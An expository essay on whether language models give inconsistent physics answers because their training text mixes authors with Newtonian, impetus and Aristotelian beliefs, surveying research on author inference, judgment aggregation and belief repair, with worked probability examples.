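# Language-model inconsistency as a mixture of many human belief systems in training text

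## What the explanation claims, and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers build one by adjusting it to predict, word by word, how an enormous body of writing continues. These programs sometimes give conflicting answers to the same physics question. For example, when asked what forces act on a ball that has been thrown straight up and is still rising, a model may answer that, ignoring the air, there is only gravity. When asked again in a new conversation, it may answer that there are two forces, gravity and the upward force of the throw, and that the ball starts to fall when the force of the throw becomes too weak. Physics textbooks give the first answer, but many people believe the second.

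One reading of such a pair is that the training text came from millions of authors who disagree about motion. An author here is whoever wrote a training document, treated as a source with one set of beliefs. A program that has learned to continue anybody's text can continue a physicist's, and also that of somebody who thinks a throw leaves a force in the ball. On this reading, the two answers conflict because they follow authors who disagree. The more obvious reading is that the program has no account of how things move and only assembles sentences that sound right.

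*GPT-3, belief, and consistency* (skybrian, 2020), a forum post about OpenAI's GPT-3 model, gave an early, informal version of the explanation. It compared the model to a library, which can hold two books that contradict each other without anything being wrong with it, so that asking which one the library believes makes little sense. skybrian guessed that GPT-3 would pick at random between two equally common versions of a text, and that its apparent belief about the shape of the earth might depend on whether the passage it was continuing read like school science or a flat-earth rant. A commenter replied that someone should test these guesses before anyone held strong views.

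### From training text to an answer

Training has two phases. In the first, pre-training, the model repeatedly reads the opening of a document, such as a book, news article or forum thread, and predicts what comes next. The result is a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting well takes factual knowledge, logical reasoning and common-sense physics. It also takes a grasp of who is writing, because lecture notes on mechanics continue differently from a post by someone who thinks a hit puts a force into a hockey puck.

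Pre-training does not favour the lecture notes for being right. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are language models rational?* that the internal states of a model that has only been pre-trained succeed when they help to capture the text, and that truth matters only so far as it helps with that. A base model therefore predicts well when it continues a muddled post with more of the same muddle.

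To produce an answer, the model uses the text so far, called its context, to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. Because each token is drawn at random, the same question can lead to different answers even though the model has not changed. The spread of those answers is called the sampling variance.

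Early words count for more than late ones. Once an answer has begun "Besides gravity, the ball still carries", few authors would continue in a Newtonian way. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) contains the clearest statement of the explanation. In this account, the model starts with no commitment to any set of beliefs, and the words accumulating in the context narrow down what sort of author could be writing.

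Text that comes before the answer can determine which beliefs the model expresses. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a short scene in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf drop in a vacuum chamber. When the scene introduced Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicts they will fall at the same rate. When it introduced Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, then explained why this is wrong. The second continuation therefore contained both a novice's belief and the correct physics. Andreas had set the model to always choose the most likely next word, so the predictions differed because of the context rather than chance.

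The context also includes everything earlier in a conversation. A new conversation starts without any earlier answers. When the model answers a follow-up question, it can continue from its earlier answer, so agreement between the two answers is weaker evidence of a settled view than it looks.

Most people never use a base model, only one that has gone through a second phase of training, called post-training. In this phase, developers adjust the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant and reinforce the answers they prefer. Hofweber and colleagues think post-training can make truth influence the model's answers in a way it did not before, since human raters can reward truthful answers. Marks and colleagues describe post-training as bringing out and refining one of the many personas that the base model can produce. A persona is a kind of author or character whose manner and beliefs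 the model can take on.

The assistant's single persona may itself be a composite, which could explain why its answers about physics are inconsistent. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) hypothesizes that post-training shapes the assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas and so risks producing a patchwork. There is some evidence that post-training reuses what the model learned in pre-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) identified internal directions that correspond to persona traits early in pre-training and found that they still steered the model after post-training. These experiments tested traits, so they don't show whether beliefs about force survive in the same way. Marks and colleagues say they do not know how complete their account is.

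### Three linked questions

A belief system is a set of claims, true or false, that one person could hold together. Several related questions are better than one at showing whether a belief system underlies the answers, because a single wrong answer could be a slip. The two systems that matter here are the Newtonian belief that motion continues without a force and the impetus belief that motion needs a force, which wears out.

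| Question | Newtonian answer | Impetus answer |
|---|---|---|
| What forces act on a ball on its way up, after it has left the hand? | Gravity, and a little air resistance. | Gravity, and an upward force from the throw that is running out. |
| Does a puck on frictionless ice slow down after the hit? | No. Nothing pushes it forwards or backwards, so it keeps its speed. | Yes. The force of the hit wears out. |
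| Somebody pushes a crate across the floor at constant speed. Is the push greater than friction? | No. The two are equal. | Yes. If the push only matched friction, nothing would be left over to keep the crate moving. |

The Newtonian column follows from one rule: an object's velocity changes only when the forces on it don't cancel. The impetus column also has a rule, which *Common sense concepts about motion* (Halloun and Hestenes, 1985) traces to medieval physics, and above all to Jean Buridan, a serious thinker of the fourteenth century. His account of a thrown stone matches the impetus answer to the ball question. He held that the thrower gives the stone a power, which the air and the stone's weight weaken until gravity prevails and the stone comes down.

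A standard tool physics teachers use to find such beliefs is the concept inventory, a multiple-choice test whose wrong options, or distractors, match common misconceptions. In *Force Concept Inventory*, Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992) called their test, the best known of its kind, "a probe of belief systems" and not a test of intelligence. Their list of misconceptions covers all three questions. It includes the beliefs that a hit supplies impetus, that impetus dissipates, and that motion occurs only when a force overcomes resistance.

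The answers in each column are less tightly connected than the table suggests. Buridan blamed the air and gravity for the weakening, so on his theory a puck that met no resistance should keep going. The theory meant here is a different version, in which the force wears out on its own. Hestenes and colleagues also file the crate belief under resistance and the other two under impetus. *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory with Modified Module Analysis* (2019) lists impetus and "motion implies force" as separate misconceptions. Somebody could believe in a force inside the rising ball and still answer the crate question correctly. So a natural line of thought links the impetus answers, but one answer out of line with the other two need not be a contradiction.

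### Contradiction between answers and inside one

The two answers about the ball came from separate conversations, and each made sense when read alone. A model can also contradict itself within a single answer. Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt, in *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions*, gave the Force Concept Inventory to the ChatGPT of 2023. One question concerned a puck that receives an instantaneous sideways kick on a frictionless surface. One answer included the correct statement that no force could slow the puck, but also the claim that it would follow a curve because of "the force acting on it", although the kick was over. Gregorcic and Pendrill (2023), in *ChatGPT and the frustrated Socrates*, asked for the acceleration of a teddy bear at the top of its flight. The replies were often full of contradictions, and patient questioning did little to clear them up.

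The difference matters because the explanation predicts that contradictions will be much less common within texts than between them. Under this explanation, called the author mixture here, each generated text follows one author's beliefs, and the author varies from text to text.

Andreas built a toy case that behaves this way, an imaginary encyclopedia in which each article has one author. A third of the authors believe a set of claims A, a third believe a different set B, and a third believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles, each ten claims long and unlabeled by author. The network's own articles contradicted one another, as the training articles had. Individually, 31% of them fitted an A-author, 33% a B-author, and 36% only an author who believes everything. A simple classifier could identify the type of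 author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas fixed the starting state to the average for A-articles, the network produced A-claims 89% of the time.

Those 36% of articles can contradict themselves without any mistake by the network, because some of its authors contradict themselves. Real authors do too. Halloun and Hestenes tested 478 university physics students at the start of their course and classed 65% as mainly impetus thinkers, 17% as mainly Newtonian and 18% as mainly Aristotelian (followers of an older theory in which a thing stops as soon as nothing pushes it). Yet nearly every student mixed the theories. For example, 47% answered at least once as if an object slows down when no net force acts on it, which is the impetus answer to the puck question, but only 1% did so consistently across similar tasks. Students were more consistent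 in believing that an object needs an impetus to keep moving, with 65% showing this belief at least once and about 40% showing it consistently.

If single authors waver that much, a contradiction within one answer does not refute the author-mixture explanation, since the answer may faithfully follow one muddled author. But if the explanation can attribute any contradiction to some muddled author, it rules out very little. It is useful only where the belief systems are fairly coherent.

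### The rival explanations

Five explanations compete for the same inconsistent answers.

- A mixture of belief systems. The model has learned the Newtonian account and the impetus account, and each answer follows one of them.
- No account of physics at all. The model has picked up which words tend to go with balls, pucks and crates, and a right answer means only that the right phrase was a common one.
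- A single wrong account. The model applies one mistaken theory throughout. Some of its answers will happen to agree with Newton's, so the set can look inconsistent to a physicist, but the same question should get the same answer every time.
- Disconnected fragments. The model has many small rules, each tied to a kind of situation (effort wears out, the stronger push wins), and nothing makes them agree. Halloun and Hestenes describe their students' ideas in much this way, as loose bundles.
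- Noise from wording or sampling. The model leans firmly towards one account, and an odd phrase in the question or an unlucky draw knocks an answer off it.

These can combine. A mixture of authors who each hold fragments is a good hypothesis, and perhaps the natural one given Halloun and Hestenes's figures. The mixture also needs random sampling, or a change of context, to get from one author to another, so attributing the inconsistency to sampling is no objection to it. The dispute is over whether the draw selects between whole accounts of motion or between stray words.

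The best explanation may also differ from model to model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that apparently incompatible answers, and answers that shift with the framing of a question, are much less common in the most capable models, so the ChatGPT of 2023 is a poor guide to them. The paper also distinguishes three things that might hold a belief: the base model, the model together with a particular context, and a persona. If an answer to a physics question changes from one conversation to the next, that is evidence against the base model having a stable belief, but the model in a particular context, or a persona, might still have one.

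### A modest claim and a strong one

The modest form of the explanation claims that inconsistent answers do not by themselves show that the language model lacks a model of physics. The strong form claims that the mixture of belief systems in the training text causes the inconsistency.

Andreas's toy network strongly supports the modest form. It could write as an A-author when Andreas set it up to, although someone who saw only its articles would find them so contradictory that they might think it had learned neither A nor B. Andreas concludes in a footnote that when a model learns from people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to have a belief about any given proposition. Andreas grants that the toy has limits. Its authors recite lists of claims, whereas an account of motion has to yield answers about situations that no author has described, and real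 models infer their authors much less cleanly.

Even so, the modest form of the explanation implies only that a model can give inconsistent answers about physics and still contain the Newtonian account. A model with no account of physics would give inconsistent answers too, so researchers still have to find out whether the Newtonian account is there.

The strong form is a causal claim and implies much more. If it is right, a larger share of impetus believers in the training text should produce a larger share of impetus answers, and a context that points to one kind of author should make the answers consistent. The impetus answers about the ball, the puck and the crate should also tend to occur together, since they come from the same imagined author. None of this follows from the modest form. A model could have a good Newtonian account and still get the crate wrong because the question was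 phrased oddly.

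## Writing the explanation as a mixture of whole authors

Suppose that every training document has one author, whose beliefs stay the same from the first sentence to the last. A model that has learned these documents perfectly gives any text this probability:

P(text) = w₁ × P(text | author 1) + w₂ × P(text | author 2) + …

P(text | author 1) is the probability that author 1 would write exactly this text. The weight w₁ is the chance that a document drawn at random from the training text is by author 1, and the weights add up to 1. Authors who would answer alike can share one term. For the questions about the ball, the puck and the crate, millions of authors fall into two groups, Newtonian and impetus, and the sum of the weights in each group is the mixture weight of its belief system.

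We first compute the probability of the whole text under each author, then average over authors. An author who claims in the first sentence that the throw leaves a force in the ball therefore also writes the second. The rival account, sentence-wise voting, averages over authors separately for each sentence and carries nothing over from one sentence to the next.

The weights depend on how much text each kind of author wrote, rather than how many such authors there are. Physics teachers presumably write more about pucks on frictionless ice than everyone else combined, so the Newtonian weight for that question could be high even if most people hold the impetus belief. The wording of a question is also context, so it shifts the weights before the model produces a word.

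### How an answer shifts the weights

After each sentence, Bayes' rule multiplies each author's weight by the probability that this author would have written the sentence, then divides the results by their sum so that the new weights add up to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Newtonian author has weight 0.6 and the impetus author 0.4, and that each answers by their own belief 90% of the time and gives the other answer 10% of the time. In a fresh context, the model gives the Newtonian answer to the puck question with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

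Suppose the model gives the Newtonian answer and is then asked the crate question in the same context. The Newtonian author accounts for 0.54 of the 0.58 probability of that first answer, so the Newtonian weight rises to 0.54 / 0.58 = 0.931. The model then gives a Newtonian answer to the crate question with probability 0.931 × 0.9 + 0.069 × 0.1 = 0.845. If the first answer had been the impetus one, the Newtonian weight would have dropped to 0.06 / 0.42 = 0.143, and the probability of a Newtonian answer to the crate question would be 0.214.

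| Answers already in the context | Newtonian weight | Probability that the next answer is Newtonian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.580 |
| One Newtonian | 0.931 | 0.845 |
| One impetus | 0.143 | 0.214 |
| One of each | 0.600 | 0.580 |
| Two Newtonian | 0.992 | 0.893 |

The odds start at 3 to 2 in favour of the Newtonian author. Each Newtonian answer multiplies them by nine (0.9 / 0.1) and each impetus answer divides them by nine, so one answer of each kind returns them to 3 to 2. However many Newtonian answers the model gives, the probability that the next one is Newtonian never passes 0.9, because even the Newtonian author gives an impetus answer one time in ten.

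Over many runs, the second answer, like the first, is Newtonian 58% of the time, since 0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.214 = 0.58. But two answers conflict 18% of the time in a single context and 49% of the time in two fresh ones, and a test can look for this difference.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that authors follow their own belief 90% of the time. The physics students whom Halloun and Hestenes tested mixed their theories freely. If real authors follow their own belief only 60% of the time, a fresh answer is Newtonian with probability 0.52, and the next one is Newtonian with probability 0.54 after a Newtonian answer and 0.50 after an impetus answer. It would take thousands of repeated answers to tell these probabilities apart. The example also assumes that slips are independent, which fails if, say, most impetus authors get the crate right.

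The program doesn't pick an author, and it doesn't need to. Drawing one word at a time from the weighted mix of authors, and updating the weights after each word, produces each text with the same probability as choosing one author by weight and letting that author write the whole text.

### The encyclopedia as a mixture

Andreas's imaginary encyclopedia follows this formula, with equal weight on three types of author: A-type authors, B-type authors, and O-type authors, who believe everything in both sets. The network trained on it was a small recurrent one, which reads one claim at a time and carries information from earlier claims forward only in its internal state. If the network tracks who is probably writing, it must store that information there.

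The classifier that found it there, called a probe, read the state at the fifth claim. Its 98% accuracy is about the best possible if the two sets share no claims and are equally large, and if authors pick evenly among the claims they believe (the write-up does not settle these details). Under these assumptions, an O-type author draws the first five claims from the same set in one of every sixteen articles, and even a perfect classifier would attribute those articles to an A- or B-type author. O-type authors write a third of the encyclopedia, so a perfect classifier would be right 97.9% of the time.

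Only an O-type author could have written 36% of the network's own articles, slightly more than a third. The excess may be chance, but the network's lapses would also raise this share, because an article that drifts from A-claims into a B-claim looks exactly like O-type work. When Andreas set the starting state to the A-type average, all the output that was not A-type was O-type.

The probe shows that a network trained only to predict the next claim learns information about the author that it was never given. Setting the state shows that this information also governs what the network produces next.

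### Averaging over belief states

The same formula appears in linguistics. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, average over belief states, which are full descriptions of what a speaker takes the facts to be. They weight each state by the probability that a contributor to the training text holds it. Their example is a text that begins "We swung our swords. That was ever so long ago." The term for a Viking hero contributes far more to the sum than the term for a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker.

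They wanted to know whether a model trained only on text could learn which sentences entail which. In their simplest case, speakers choose at random among all the sentences they believe. Then sentence x entails sentence y exactly when, after x, the text is as likely to continue with y as to repeat x.

In the proof, anyone who has said x believes it and might say it again. If x entails y, every such speaker also believes y and is just as likely to say y as to repeat x. If x does not entail y, some belief state includes x but not y. Speakers in that state never say y, so y is less likely overall than a repeat of x. Other speakers can't make up the difference, because every term in the sum is zero or positive.

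So text can preserve logical relations even when its authors disagree. A perfect model of text by Newtonian and impetus authors would still contain information about which sentences follow from which, though it would also produce many false sentences. Merrill and colleagues point out that false output is compatible with their assumption, which only requires speakers to be sincere.

They also prove a version for more realistic speakers, who try to be informative and brief. But these theorems assume an ideal model. They estimate that checking entailment between four-word sentences by counting frequencies would take about ten billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training text, and that ten-word sentences would take about ten million times more. They suspect that current neural models estimate the probability of rare text too poorly to make up for the missing data.

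A further problem for physics is that a belief state here is a possible state of the world, so the sum has no term for anyone whose beliefs contradict each other. This leaves out Andreas's O-type authors and probably many of the students in Halloun and Hestenes's classrooms.

### Models that infer who is writing

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues that real networks should behave this way. Training reduces prediction error, which is lowest when the model's probability for each next token equals the true probability given everything before it. If the documents come from several sources, and each document comes from only one of them, that true probability depends on which source is likely. To reach the lowest error, a model must therefore use the context to narrow down the source.

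Riechers and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on artificial sources for which they could calculate the ideal error at each position. The networks' error converged to the calculated curve. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used a simple linear map to recover, from the activations inside such networks, the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the source's hidden states. These results concern simple sources and nearly perfect learning. The theory describes the best possible predictor, not how close a model trained on the whole web comes to it.

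Andreas also describes evidence from human-written data, an experiment in which Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. Reviews are a natural mixture because reviewers disagree with each other about products but seldom contradict themselves within one review. A single unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, with 92% accuracy on film reviews, and fixing that unit at a high or low value changed the tone of the reviews the network produced.

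Chess allows a sharper test because players have numerical ratings. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a language model on 16 million human games written out as moves, with no ratings in the text. A probe on the trained model distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe on an untrained network reached 69.3%, so what the model learned is better measured by the difference of 21.2 percentage points.

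Karvonen then averaged the model's internal activity over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak players, and used the difference to adjust the model's skill. Subtracting it from the model's activity cut the win rate against a weak chess engine from 69.6% to 11.9%. Adding it barely helped in ordinary games, but raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves.

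Karvonen suggests that random moves look like the work of bad players, so the model continues as a bad player would. This is what the formula would predict. The rating probe classed 99.4% of 4,000 games that began with random moves as low skill. An evaluator who saw only those games would have underestimated what the model could do.

The result fits the author mixture well, though such openings are unlike anything in the training games and could hurt the model's play in other ways.

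A chess model can also play badly without having lost the relevant knowledge. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, which predicts human moves and is given the player's rating, so it does not have to infer it. The study used positions where the model blunders at a low rating and finds the best move at a high one. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy barely varied with the rating. Retraining only the last layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%.

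The setup explains some of that recovery, because the retrained layer learned from the best moves and the model could already solve the positions at a high rating. Still, the information needed for good play was present in the model while it was playing badly. It is less clear whether the same holds for physics, because chess skill runs along a single scale, whereas the impetus belief is a different theory from Newton's rather than a weaker version of it.

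In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested the updating of mixture weights in a real language model. They filled the context of Llama-3.1-8B, a post-trained model, with yes-or-no answers that all suited one persona, then measured the probability that the next answer would suit it too. Bayes' rule with two hypotheses, this persona or anything else, predicts an S-shaped curve, in which the probability changes little at first, then rises rapidly, then levels off. They found this curve, and their fitted formula's predictions for settings left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

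In the worked example, which follows the textbook rule, every Newtonian answer multiplies the odds by nine. But in Llama, later answers counted for less than earlier ones, so the weights in a real model probably move less over a long conversation than the example implies. The experiments also concerned personas and their attitudes, and did not include physics questions like the one about pucks.

### Contradictions inside one text

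The formula is worst at explaining texts that contradict themselves. Andreas opens with a GPT-3 sample in which the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then recalls that she always made it for them in childhood. It is hard to imagine an author who believes both. Random sampling doesn't explain the contradiction either, because here too the model chose the most likely word at every step.

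Andreas concedes that such errors are failures to infer an author. He suggests that they occur because hidden properties are hard to learn from unlabelled text, an author's full set of beliefs does not fit into the context, and a network does only a fixed amount of computation per word. The second explanation is dated, since it refers to contexts of a few thousand tokens. To address the first problem, Andreas proposes labelling even a small number of documents with what their authors believed and wanted.

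The assumption of one author per document is part of the problem. A forum thread has many authors, and a good physics textbook states the impetus belief to refute it. A model that has learned from such pages will sometimes be right to switch authors partway through a document. The formula can allow for this by giving the author a small chance of changing at each sentence. But each such allowance makes the explanation harder to refute, and if the author changes often enough, the formula becomes sentence-wise voting.

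### Whether the whole model believes anything

If the author mixture is right, no author in the worked example has a confidence of 0.58. The Newtonian author gives the Newtonian answer 90% of the time, and the impetus author gives it 10% of the time. The example illustrates the footnote on belief in which Andreas attributes beliefs only to the individual authors whom the model imitates in a given context.

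The target was *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021), which attributes beliefs to the model itself. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we may as well call a raccoon's information about its surroundings a belief, because that is how we predict what the raccoon will do. On this view, belief comes in degrees, and we measure it by consistency.

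The models Hase and colleagues tested were small and did not do very well. On one set of factual questions, the models gave the same answer to 69.5% of pairs of paraphrases, and on another only 25.8%. When a model correctly accepted a claim such as "a viper is a vertebrate", it was right 85.6% of the time about a consequence, such as that a viper has a brain. A model that rejects the consequence should also reject the original claim, but the models did so only 16.5% of the time. Hase and colleagues conclude that the models have belief-like qualities to a limited extent.

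These numbers don't settle the dispute. Andreas would expect poor consistency, but the tested models had further training on questions with one correct label each, which should have reduced the influence of disagreeing authors. The failure to reason backwards from a viper's brain also looks more like a gap in logic than a switch between authors.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) shows why it matters in practice whether a model simulates many authors or has beliefs of its own. It concerns attempts to correct a single false belief by adjusting a model's internal numbers. If the model simulates authors, it is unclear whose belief the adjustment changes, and a correction that works in one context may fail in another that calls up a different persona. Post-training for truthfulness could give a model beliefs of its own, but according to the paper, it is unknown how far current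 post-training does this rather than leaving the authors' beliefs in place.

Hofweber and colleagues hold that norms of coherence apply to a model trained for truthfulness, so a contradiction in its present state is a fault. They think norms for changing one's mind, such as Bayesian updating, do not yet apply to many models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for them. The arithmetic above is compatible with this view, since the probability of a Newtonian answer rises from 0.58 to 0.845 because of evidence about who is writing, not about crates.

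In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) think that the question is largely empirical. An investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies, and a program that only predicts text might likewise do better by keeping track of what is true. They propose finding out which hidden variables a model uses to predict text. A model might well use both who the author is and what is true.

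In the formula, successful training for truthfulness would push one weight towards 1. If the Newtonian weight is 0.99 and the rate of slips is still 10%, a fresh answer to the puck question is Newtonian 89.2% of the time, compared with 90% for a single Newtonian author.

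## Writing the explanation as a vote on each sentence

Under sentence-wise voting, if two thirds of authors in the training text assert a claim, the model gives it about a two-thirds probability of being true, whatever the model has already written in the same text. This is plausible because training pushes a model to match the frequencies in its training text. But because each sentence is decided separately, the model can end up with a set of claims that no author would accept, even if every author is consistent.

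### A majority that contradicts itself

Take three claims about a hockey puck:

- A: the puck is still moving after the hit.
- B: whatever moves has a forward force on it.
- C: a forward force acts on the puck.

Anyone who accepts A and B has to accept C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 (impetus) | yes | yes | yes |
| Author 2 (Newtonian) | yes | no | no |
| Author 3 (Aristotelian) | no | yes | no |
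| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The Aristotelian author expects the puck to stop when the stick leaves it. All three authors are consistent, but the majority inconsistently holds that the puck is moving, that whatever moves has a forward force on it, and that no forward force acts on the puck.

Legal scholars found the same pattern in courts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes three judges who must decide whether a contract forbade an action, whether the defendant did it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable. Their votes can fall as in the table, with a majority accepting each ground for liability but a majority finding the defendant not liable. Pettit named the problem the discursive dilemma in 2001.

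*Paradoxes*, an introduction to the theory, explains that the dilemma needs a set of at least three claims that cannot all be true, although the claims in any smaller selection from the set can all be true. "A, B and not C" is such a set. Two claims are not enough, because two majorities always share at least one author, who would have to believe both claims.

An inconsistent set of verdicts also requires more than two belief systems. If every author were either Newtonian or an impetus believer, the verdicts would match the larger group's beliefs on every claim. With the Aristotelians included, the dilemma about the puck arises only if none of the three groups has a majority. Halloun and Hestenes's students would not have produced it. If we treat their 65% impetus, 17% Newtonian and 18% Aristotelian thinkers as pure cases, 82% accept A, 83% accept B and 65% accept C, which is a consistent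 impetus verdict.

The vote shares do not contradict each other. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) discusses rules for combining several people's probabilities, and a weighted average of consistent opinions always yields consistent probabilities. In the table, A and B each have a share of two thirds, so the probability that both are true must be at least one third, and C's share is exactly one third. The contradiction appears only when the shares become yes-or-no verdicts. A model does something similar at low temperature, when it nearly always gives the more likely answer. If asked about A, B and C in separate contexts, it would then contradict itself in the same way nearly every time.

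### A hundred and twenty simulated societies

In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) used invented authors to test whether a network trained on disagreeing authors votes. They created 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author ranks some or all of 200 items, and the members of a society share between none and three quarters of the ranking as common knowledge. The items are symbols, but Betz and Richardson suggest thinking of them as tennis players ranked by height.

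Each society wrote about 100,000 short texts, with equal contributions from its authors. Authors wrote only what they believed, often as arguments such as "player 1 is taller than player 2, player 2 is taller than player 3, so player 1 is taller than player 3." Betz and Richardson then trained a new T5 transformer model on each society's texts. The models learned to fill in missing words and to continue unfinished texts.

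Betz and Richardson measured a belief by hiding the word for "taller" or "smaller" in a single sentence and reading the probability the model gave to "taller". They compared this probability with the vote share, which counts an author as 1 for asserting the sentence, 0 for asserting its opposite, and 0.5 for having no view or being unable to express it.

The two numbers were close when more than two thirds of the authors had a view they could express, with a typical gap of 10 to 15 percentage points (an average squared difference of 0.010 to 0.024). When no author had such a view, the typical gap was 34 to 44 points. The vote share is then 0.5 by definition, so the models gave confident answers to questions that their authors had never addressed. Voting can't explain those answers, although some of them may be sensible inferences from what the authors did write.

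To score consistency, Betz and Richardson took three claims that cannot all be true, such as "1 is taller than 2", "2 is taller than 3" and "3 is taller than 1". They then added the model's two lowest confidences in these claims. A sum above 1 is a violation, and the excess measures its size. For example, confidences of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 pass because the two lowest add up to 0.9, while 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 fail by 0.2.

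Some models violated as many as one in five of these constraints, which is a high rate. A model that answered every question by tossing a coin, with complete confidence, would violate one in eight, and a model whose confidences were spread evenly at random between 0 and 1 would violate one in four.

But the score is stricter than probability theory. Ten consistent authors could produce the failing example of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 if five of them rejected only the first claim, three only the second and two only the third. The physics students' shares of 82% for A, 83% for B and 35% for "not C" also fail, because the two lowest add up to 1.17. Yet the students' majority verdicts are consistent, so the figure of one in five includes cases that are not discursive dilemmas.

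Models tended to violate more constraints when their societies' vote shares also violated more, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson take this as strong evidence that voting causes the inconsistency, "for lack of an alternative explanation". But the pattern could also arise because text by authors who disagree widely is harder to learn, which would leave the model with noisier confidences. The correlation also accounts for only about 29% of the variation between models. Finding that a model and its society failed on the same sets of three claims would be better evidence, but this analysis only compares their overall rates.

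Some of the inconsistency can arise without disagreement. In half of the societies, authors could compare only items that were close together in their ranking. They could write that 1 is taller than 2 and 2 is taller than 3, but not that 1 is taller than 3 if those two were too far apart. A missing comparison counts as 0.5, so even a unanimous society can have shares of 1, 1 and 0.5 for the claims that 1 is taller than 2, 2 is taller than 3, and 3 is taller than 1. These claims cannot all be true, so their probabilities can add up to at most 2, but the shares add up to 2.5. Betz and Richardson found that, other things being equal, models were less consistent when their training text left out such consequences. Writers on physics leave them out too, since someone who believes that every moving object needs a force may never write that a particular moving puck has one.

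### Repairing the beliefs by training on the model's own reasoning

Betz and Richardson then tried to remove the inconsistencies without giving the models new information. They borrowed the idea from reflective equilibrium, a method that the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls described, in which people gradually adjust their beliefs until the beliefs support each other.

At each of 600 steps, the program picked sentences to which the model assigned high confidence and had the model continue from them. It kept the sentences from the continuations that the model rated most probable, hid the word for "taller" or "smaller" in each, and trained the model to fill it in. In one group of models, trained on texts from societies of 15 authors who disagreed widely and could compare only nearby items, violations fell from about 15% to under 4%. When Betz and Richardson instead gave the models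 the same amount of extra training on the original texts, there was no comparable improvement.

They attribute the result to how the models write. The writers of the training text disagreed about the facts, but the models still learned from them how to draw conclusions. In the text the models generated, far more sentences followed from earlier ones than contradicted them. Sometimes a model wrote a conclusion that it rejected when asked about it separately, and training on that text then raised its confidence in the conclusion. The models' beliefs changed most at the start and later settled.

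The inconsistency that comes from voting is therefore not permanent, at least in this setting, because a model with clashing confidences can also have the means to notice and reduce the clash. But the repair makes beliefs consistent with each other whether or not they are true. A model that starts from A and B and writes down C will become a consistent impetus believer, although only one of the three authors holds that view. If it starts from A and "not C", it will give up B and end up with Newton's view. The simulated authors also all reason by the same rules. Authors who write about motion disagree about some of the rules, because impetus believers infer a force whenever something moves and Newtonians don't. I would not expect training on such mixed reasoning to work as smoothly.

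A follow-up, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), repeated the procedure with 60 new societies. Before the repair, models could still violate more than 15% of constraints, under a slightly different rule. Betz and Richardson then taught the repaired models one claim that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. Models that kept training on their own texts accepted the claim and adjusted their other beliefs fairly well, while models that trained on the new claim alone also accepted it but became badly inconsistent. This suggests that training a model on one correct sentence about pucks may do little for its answers about crates, and could make its answers worse as a set.

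### From invented rankings to real text

Betz and Richardson say that their study only suggests hypotheses about models trained on ordinary writing. The artificial language in their study has no negation, no quantifiers and only one kind of sentence. No ranking in it is the true one, so the experiments can't show whether a model would favour the truth over a popular error. They also don't know whether other ways of training would reduce or worsen the inconsistency. DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, a summary of the two papers for a general audience, goes further and describes the initial views of language models as based on hearsay.

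One of Betz and Richardson's examples of inconsistency is hard to explain by voting. XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on real text in many languages, placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. Warsaw and Berlin are at nearly the same latitude, so writers might confuse which is farther north, but hardly anybody writes that Paris is north of Warsaw. That error looks more like a case of disconnected fragments. Betz and Richardson present voting as one explanation alongside the others.

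A model's actual answers allow a rough check of this explanation. If three claims cannot all be true, every consistent author rejects at least one of them, so the three vote shares can't add up to more than 2. If a model is 90% confident in each of three such claims, A, B and "not C", the sum is 2.7, and voting among consistent authors can't be the whole cause. The check is not decisive, because authors leave things unsaid and different people write about different claims. Betz and Richardson also found that most of their models were more confident than the vote shares justified.

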